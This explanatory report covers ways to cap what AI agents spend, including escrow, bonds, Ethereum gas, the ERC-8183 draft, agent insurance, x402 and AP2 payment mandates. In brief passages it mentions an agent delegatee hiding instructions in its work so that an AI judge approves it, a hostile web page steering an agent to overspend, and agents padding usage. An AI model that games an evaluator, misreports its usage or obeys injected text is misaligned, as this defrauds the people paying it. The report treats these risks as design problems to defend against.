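Escrow limits how much the delegatee can collect, but not how much its agent can spend on accounts or keys the delegator has lent it. Suppose the agent gets stuck in a loop, uses $400 of model calls on the delegator's key and then fails. The escrow program returns the $76 held in escrow, but the delegator still owes the model provider $400 because the provider is not a party to the escrow.

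The most the delegator can lose in spending is

*F* + *P* + *K*

*F* is the fee in escrow, *P* is the money provided for purchases or trades, and *K* is the sum of the enforced caps on all lent accounts, including any overspending that slow enforcement allows. *K* is zero if the delegatee works entirely on its own accounts. With a $76 fee, $500 to spend and a cloud account capped at $1,000, the total *F* + *P* + *K* is $1,576, or $1,500 if the fee is refunded. If any lent account has no cap, the total has no limit, regardless of how the escrow is designed.

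### Prepaid computation on Ethereum

Ethereum, a blockchain for smart contracts, makes users prepay for computation. Each operation uses a published number of units called gas. A simple transfer of money takes 21,000 units. Cantina's security audit *Coinbase x402* puts hashing data, or computing a short fingerprint of it, at 30 units plus 6 for every 32 bytes. Whoever requests a run sets a gas limit and the highest price they will pay per unit. The network takes the maximum from their account, runs the program and returns the value of the unused gas.

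Suppose the limit is 200,000 units and each unit costs a thousandth of a cent, so the run can cost at most $2. If it finishes after 120,000 units, the sender pays $1.20. If it is still running at 200,000, the network stops it and undoes every change it made, but the sender still pays the full $2.

The sender pays for the failed run because the network's computers did the work. If failed runs were free, an attacker could keep those computers busy with endless loops. The limit also removes the need to predict whether a program will ever finish, which no method can do for every program.

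A program can pass part of its gas to another program it calls, much as an agent can divide its budget among sub-agents. If the second program uses up its share, the network undoes only that program's changes, and the first can continue with the gas it kept.

Ethereum's gas limits are stricter than most caps on AI agents because many computers repeat each run and must agree on how much gas it used. The party that collects the fee therefore can't misreport the amount, whereas a model provider could misreport hidden tokens. Ethereum can undo a failed run because the run changed only the blockchain's own records. An AI agent that exhausts its budget may already have sent emails or rented servers, and stopping the agent does not undo those actions.

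### How large a bond has to be

Suppose the delegatee gains *g* from overuse, and the delegator catches it and takes its bond *B* with probability *q*. Overuse then earns the delegatee *g* − *qB* on average. The bond deters it if this amount is zero or less, so the bond must satisfy

*B* ≥ *g*/*q*

If overuse is worth $200 and the chance of losing the bond is one in four, the bond must be at least $800 for the expected loss to match the gain. If the chance is one in 20, the bond must be at least $4,000.

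In this calculation, the delegatee keeps the $200 gain even when caught. If it must repay that gain as well as forfeit the bond, it keeps the $200 only three times in four, and a $600 bond is enough. Withholding the $76 fee when the delegatee is caught has the same effect as adding $76 to the bond.

Mistaken penalties, by contrast, raise the required bond. If an honest delegatee loses its bond with probability *w*, the condition becomes (*q* − *w*)*B* ≥ *g*. With *w* at 2%, the bond rises from $800 to about $870. An honest delegatee also loses about $17 per job on average, which it has to add to its price.

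The formula works only if *g* has a limit, because the delegatee chooses how much to overuse. An $800 bond that deters a $200 gain will not deter a $5,000 one. A spending ceiling sets that limit. If the delegatee charges by usage, keeps 75 cents of each dollar as profit and cannot charge more than $100, it can gain at most $75 from overuse. A $300 bond then deters it if the chance of losing the bond is one in four. A saboteur is harder to deter because it also values the delegator's loss, and nobody else knows how much it values that loss.

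### Who can afford one

Bonds are cheap to hold but require capital. If borrowing costs 10% a year, an $800 bond for a six-hour job costs about five cents. But a delegatee that runs 1,000 such jobs at once needs $800,000, and a newcomer with $5,000 can take only six at a time. Large operators therefore have an advantage that doesn't depend on the quality of their work.

A good reputation can replace part of the bond, because a delegatee that cheats may lose future business. If being caught would also cost it $600 in future profits, a $200 bond deters the same $200 gain. This works only if the delegatee can't start again under a new name. Tomašev and colleagues list false identities among the threats to agent markets, and suggest capping the value of transactions for agents with little reputation. A newcomer could then begin with small jobs that need small bonds. An insurer could also guarantee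 the delegatee's performance for a fee, as with performance bonds in construction.

### Disputes and false claims

A delegator may also cheat by rejecting good work to recover the fee, which the matching bond is meant to discourage. Suppose the winner of a dispute receives the loser's $800 bond, and the panel gets one ruling in ten wrong. A delegator that challenges good work gains $876 one time in ten and loses $800 the other nine, for an average loss of $632. Without a matching bond, it would gain $88 on average.

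A panel judging subjective work, such as a logo, may do little better than guess. If it is wrong half the time, the false claim earns $38 on average even with the matching bond. The parties could remove this incentive by destroying forfeited bonds instead of awarding them to the winner. But an honest delegator would then risk $800 to recover $76, so a challenge would be worthwhile only if the delegator were more than 91% sure of winning.

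A bond may not deter a delegator that doesn't need to profit from its claim. Tomašev and colleagues describe a delegator that reports false failures to damage a competitor's reputation, and such a delegator may be willing to lose its bond. A delegatee can also cheat, by hiding instructions in its work that tell an AI judge to approve it. A human expert is less vulnerable to this but may charge more than the $76 in dispute.

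Overuse is especially hard for a panel to judge, because even an accurate token count doesn't show how much work was necessary. This makes the chance of a penalty, *q*, lower for padding than for missing work, so the bond has to be larger.

### Escrow for jobs on a blockchain

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, draft of February 2026) proposes a standard escrow program for agent jobs on Ethereum and compatible networks. The delegator names a delegatee, a deadline and an evaluator, the only party that can approve submitted work.

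| State of the job | Who can act | Where the money is |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Delegator funds or cancels the job | With the delegator |
| Funded | Delegatee submits work, or evaluator rejects the job | In escrow |
| Submitted | Evaluator approves or rejects the work | In escrow |
| Completed | Nobody | With the delegatee, minus any fees |
| Rejected or expired | Nobody | Back with the delegator |

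Once the deadline passes, anyone can trigger a refund of a funded or submitted job. Inaction therefore favours the delegator, whereas in the DeepMind scheme it favours the delegatee. A delegatee may submit good work and go unpaid because the evaluator did nothing. The delegator may also be the evaluator, and can then take the work, wait for the deadline and recover its money. The draft has no bonds or appeal, but for valuable jobs it recommends reputation records or staking (deposits that a dishonest evaluator would lose).

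In the draft's sample program, the evaluator can earn a percentage of the price, but only if it approves the work. On a $100 job with a 2% fee, it earns $2 for approving and nothing for rejecting. In the forum thread on *ERC-8183*, a developer proposes that evaluators post a stake and receive jobs partly at random, so that the delegator can't choose a friendly one. The developer notes that an evaluator must stand to lose more than it could gain from corruption, which is the same condition as for the delegatee's bond. Another post on *ERC-8183* reports a test version with a fixed fee for each evaluation, which would remove the incentive to approve if the fee is also paid for rejections.

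The escrow program can itself have faults. Tomašev and colleagues mention reentrancy attacks, in which hostile code requests a second payout before the program has recorded the first. The draft's sample program guards against this but omits another protection that the draft's rules require. When the delegator funds a job, it should state the price it expects, and the program should refuse the payment if the price has changed. Without that check, a delegatee could see a $100 payment coming and raise the price to $1,000 just before it goes through. The program would then take $1,000 if the delegator had authorised it to withdraw that much. The money would still be in escrow, so the evaluator could return it to the delegator by rejecting the job.

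The sample program also lets an administrator replace its code, or raise the fees to 100% before a job completes, so a delegatee that relies on the escrow must trust the administrator as well.

One of the draft's examples shows how escrow can protect the fee while leaving a much larger sum exposed. A delegator hires a delegatee to exchange one digital currency for another and supplies the capital. Suppose the fee is $10 and the capital is $1,000. The fee stays in escrow, but an add-on program forwards the capital to the delegatee as soon as the job starts. If the delegatee never submits the new currency, the delegator gets back only the $10. If the delegatee submits it but the evaluator rejects the job, the add-on returns the new currency to the delegatee. In both cases, the example has no step that returns the $1,000 to the delegator.

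Docs.rs' *erc8183 0.5.0*, a listing for a software kit, gives the address of a working contract on the Monad network, so someone has deployed the design. The listing doesn't show how many jobs have gone through it. A commenter in the *ERC-8183* thread points out that the design handles only one delivery per job, which doesn't suit work such as opening an investment and closing it months later.

### Insuring money that the agent handles

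*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the money that escrow leaves exposed. Its Agentic Risk Standard, published in April 2026, keeps the delegatee's fee in escrow and adds optional insurance for money the agent must receive before anyone can check its work. Its authors come from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two companies that build payment systems for agents.

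In one example, a user wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars and agrees to a $2 fee. An underwriter, the party that takes on the risk, asks the user for a 20-cent premium and the delegatee for $1 of collateral, which works like a bond. If the exchange succeeds, the delegatee receives the fee and gets its collateral back. If it fails in a way the policy covers, the user gets the fee back and can claim the loss up to the policy's limit, and the delegatee may lose its collateral. If the user declines the premium or the delegatee refuses to post collateral, the job goes ahead only if a person explicitly accepts the whole risk.

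The standard leaves pricing to the underwriter. For a test, the researchers set the premium at

*p*(*M* − *D*)(1 + *λ*)

where *p* is the estimated chance of failure, *M* the money at risk, *D* the collateral and *λ* a surcharge for costs and profit. With $1,000 at risk, a 10% chance of failure, $500 of collateral and a 20% surcharge, the premium is $60. After a total loss, the delegatee forfeits $500 and the underwriter pays the other $500, which leaves the underwriter $440 down after the premium.

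The researchers simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. With no surcharge and perfect estimates of risk, users bought cover for 44.6% of jobs, and their average loss fell by 61%. With a 100% surcharge, they bought cover for 12.6% of jobs, and losses fell by 24%. These reductions leave out the premiums users paid, so they overstate the saving. At a fair premium, users as a group pay as much as the underwriter expects to pay them, so cover protects them from a large loss but doesn't remove the average cost of failure.

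In Hua and colleagues' simulation, the underwriter lost 1,412 when it added no surcharge. They take this as evidence that a fair premium can't cover rare large losses, but under their formulas such a premium breaks even on average, so the loss may be chance. A surcharge is still sensible, because an underwriter with no margin will sometimes run out of money. Users' losses fell most, by up to 91%, when the underwriter badly underestimated the risk. When it missed the risk entirely, it lost 67,483. The simulated underwriter kept paying claims after its balance went negative, but a real one in that position would fail and leave its customers unpaid.

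In the simulation, requiring collateral reduced failures by 12% to 23%, but only because some jobs didn't go ahead. Each delegatee's chance of failure was fixed, so the simulation didn't test whether collateral makes delegatees more careful. There were also no disputes, because every outcome was revealed truthfully.

In the Fortune article *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026), co-author Chandler Fang calls the paper a first step, with models of risk for different uses still to come. To cover overruns, the agreement would have to list a runaway cloud bill as a covered failure, and the underwriter would pay only up to the limit. An underwriter would probably want an enforced cap on the account before offering this cover, since it couldn't otherwise estimate the loss.

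### Payments up to a maximum

Agents also buy small services, such as a single model call, that cost less than a full escrow would. x402, a payment protocol that Coinbase developed, lets a web server answer a request with a price and wait for payment. Its default scheme charges an exact amount. A second scheme, "upto", suits services whose cost depends on usage. The client authorises a maximum and the server later settles the actual charge, according to Coinbase's *CdpPaymentScheme*. In an example from Base, a blockchain network, the buyer authorises 10 cents and the server charges four.

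The seller's server decides the final charge, so a seller can always take the maximum without exceeding the authorisation. Base tells sellers to define what they will charge for failures, timeouts and partial work, but a cautious buyer should treat the maximum as the price. The scheme isn't escrow because, according to Cloudflare, the facilitator (the service that checks and submits the payment) does not hold the money.

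The maximum normally applies to one request. With a 10-cent limit per request, 15,000 calls like those of the accounting agent could cost $1,500. Base therefore also recommends a cap for each session and a running total that covers every process that can spend. Some software uses the same scheme name for a limit on total spending. Verges's *Sign once, settle many times with x402* describes a version in which a user authorises $1 once and a seller charges one cent up to 100 times. A delegator has to check which version its agent uses, because a $1 limit could mean $1 in total or $1 per request.

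A third scheme, x402's *Batch Settlement*, does use escrow. The buyer deposits money and signs a voucher for each request, stating the total owed so far. After three requests at one cent each, the latest voucher is for three cents, and the seller needs to redeem only that one. The seller can't collect more than the amount on the latest voucher, and the buyer can recover the rest of the deposit. If the seller doesn't cooperate, the buyer can withdraw after a delay (one day in the documentation's example).

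By default, the deposit is five times the highest price of one request, and the buyer's software adds more when it runs low. These automatic top-ups remove the ceiling that the deposit would otherwise provide. The documentation's sample limit caps each deposit at one million token units, or $1 in the digital dollar USDC, but it doesn't cap the number of deposits. A delegator that wants to cap total spending must switch off the top-ups or limit their sum.

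Cantina found two weaknesses in "upto", a program for capped payments. The buyer's signature covered the maximum but not the final amount, so someone watching pending payments could settle one for the full maximum or for almost nothing. Coinbase fixed this by letting only a named facilitator settle the payment, so buyers and sellers now have to trust the facilitator. The second weakness let a buyer attach a huge block of useless data to a tiny payment, which increased the gas fee the facilitator pays. At Cantina's figure of 16 gas per byte, 300,000 bytes would use 4.8 million units of gas, over 200 times as much as a simple transfer. Coinbase removed the data field to prevent this.

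### Limits in the payment credential

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers purchases from shops and other sellers. The user signs mandates for the purchase and the payment on a screen that no language model controls. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who is present approves the final basket and price. Otherwise, the user signs an open mandate with limits in advance, and the agent later signs a closed mandate for each purchase.

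The merchant checks that the items fit the user's limits. The credential provider, such as a wallet company, and the card network, if one is involved, check the payment before releasing the card details or other credential. These checks must run in ordinary code, not in a language model. So even if a hostile web page persuades an agent to overspend, the agent can't get a payment above the limit through an honest provider.

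AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines these limits, among others:

| Limit | What the verifier checks | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | The payment falls between a minimum and a maximum | One payment |
| Budget | This payment plus all earlier ones stays within a maximum | Total spending |
| Recurrence | How often the agent pays, and how many times | Number of payments |
| Allowed payees | The merchant is on the user's list | Each payment |
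| Execution date | The payment falls within a date range | Each payment |
| Expiry | The mandate is still valid | The whole mandate |

A mandate for 12 monthly payments of up to $100 each lets an agent spend up to $1,200. Adding a $500 budget limits the agent to five full payments. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, which also gives a hijacked agent less time to spend.

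An AP2 budget, like a budget shared among sub-agents, works only if someone keeps a running total of spending, and not all software does this yet. Farigate, a small company whose software checks agents' payments, records AP2 budgets and recurrence limits but lists enforcing them as future work. If a user set a $500 budget there, the software would provide evidence of an overrun but would not prevent it.

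AP2 also forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, so that it can't use one permission to approve several purchases. The agent is responsible for following this rule, but the specification elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the rule protects no one unless the verifier tracks used mandates.

Confusion over units could also cause errors. The specification defines the amount range in whole cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, apparently in dollars. A program that reads cents as dollars would allow 100 times the intended amount. The current version also does not cover how one agent passes a mandate to another or how disputes are resolved, though it explains how to verify the signed records as evidence.

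Card networks are developing similar credentials. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent links the cardholder's identity and instructions to the agent's purchase in one record. The project's documentation, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, lists limits on amount, items and merchants. Software can enforce the numerical limits, but descriptive text only provides context, so an instruction such as "nothing too expensive" would not block a payment. According to a summary by Legal Context Protocol, a user's authorisation lasts about 15 minutes if the user approves the purchase directly, and one to 30 days if the agent acts alone.

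EMVCo, the standards body of the major card networks, has proposed a shared service that would address the problem of controlling total spending. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*, the service could store a mandate's status where the companies involved in a payment can check it, and the proposal covers cumulative spending limits.

MetaMask, a digital currency wallet, lets a user authorise a particular facilitator to transfer up to a set amount within a set period. The user can also grant a long-lived permission for recurring payments. The terms the user chooses determine whether the amount covers one payment, all payments in a period or all payments in total. This matters because an agent that pays every hour can make 720 payments in a 30-day month.
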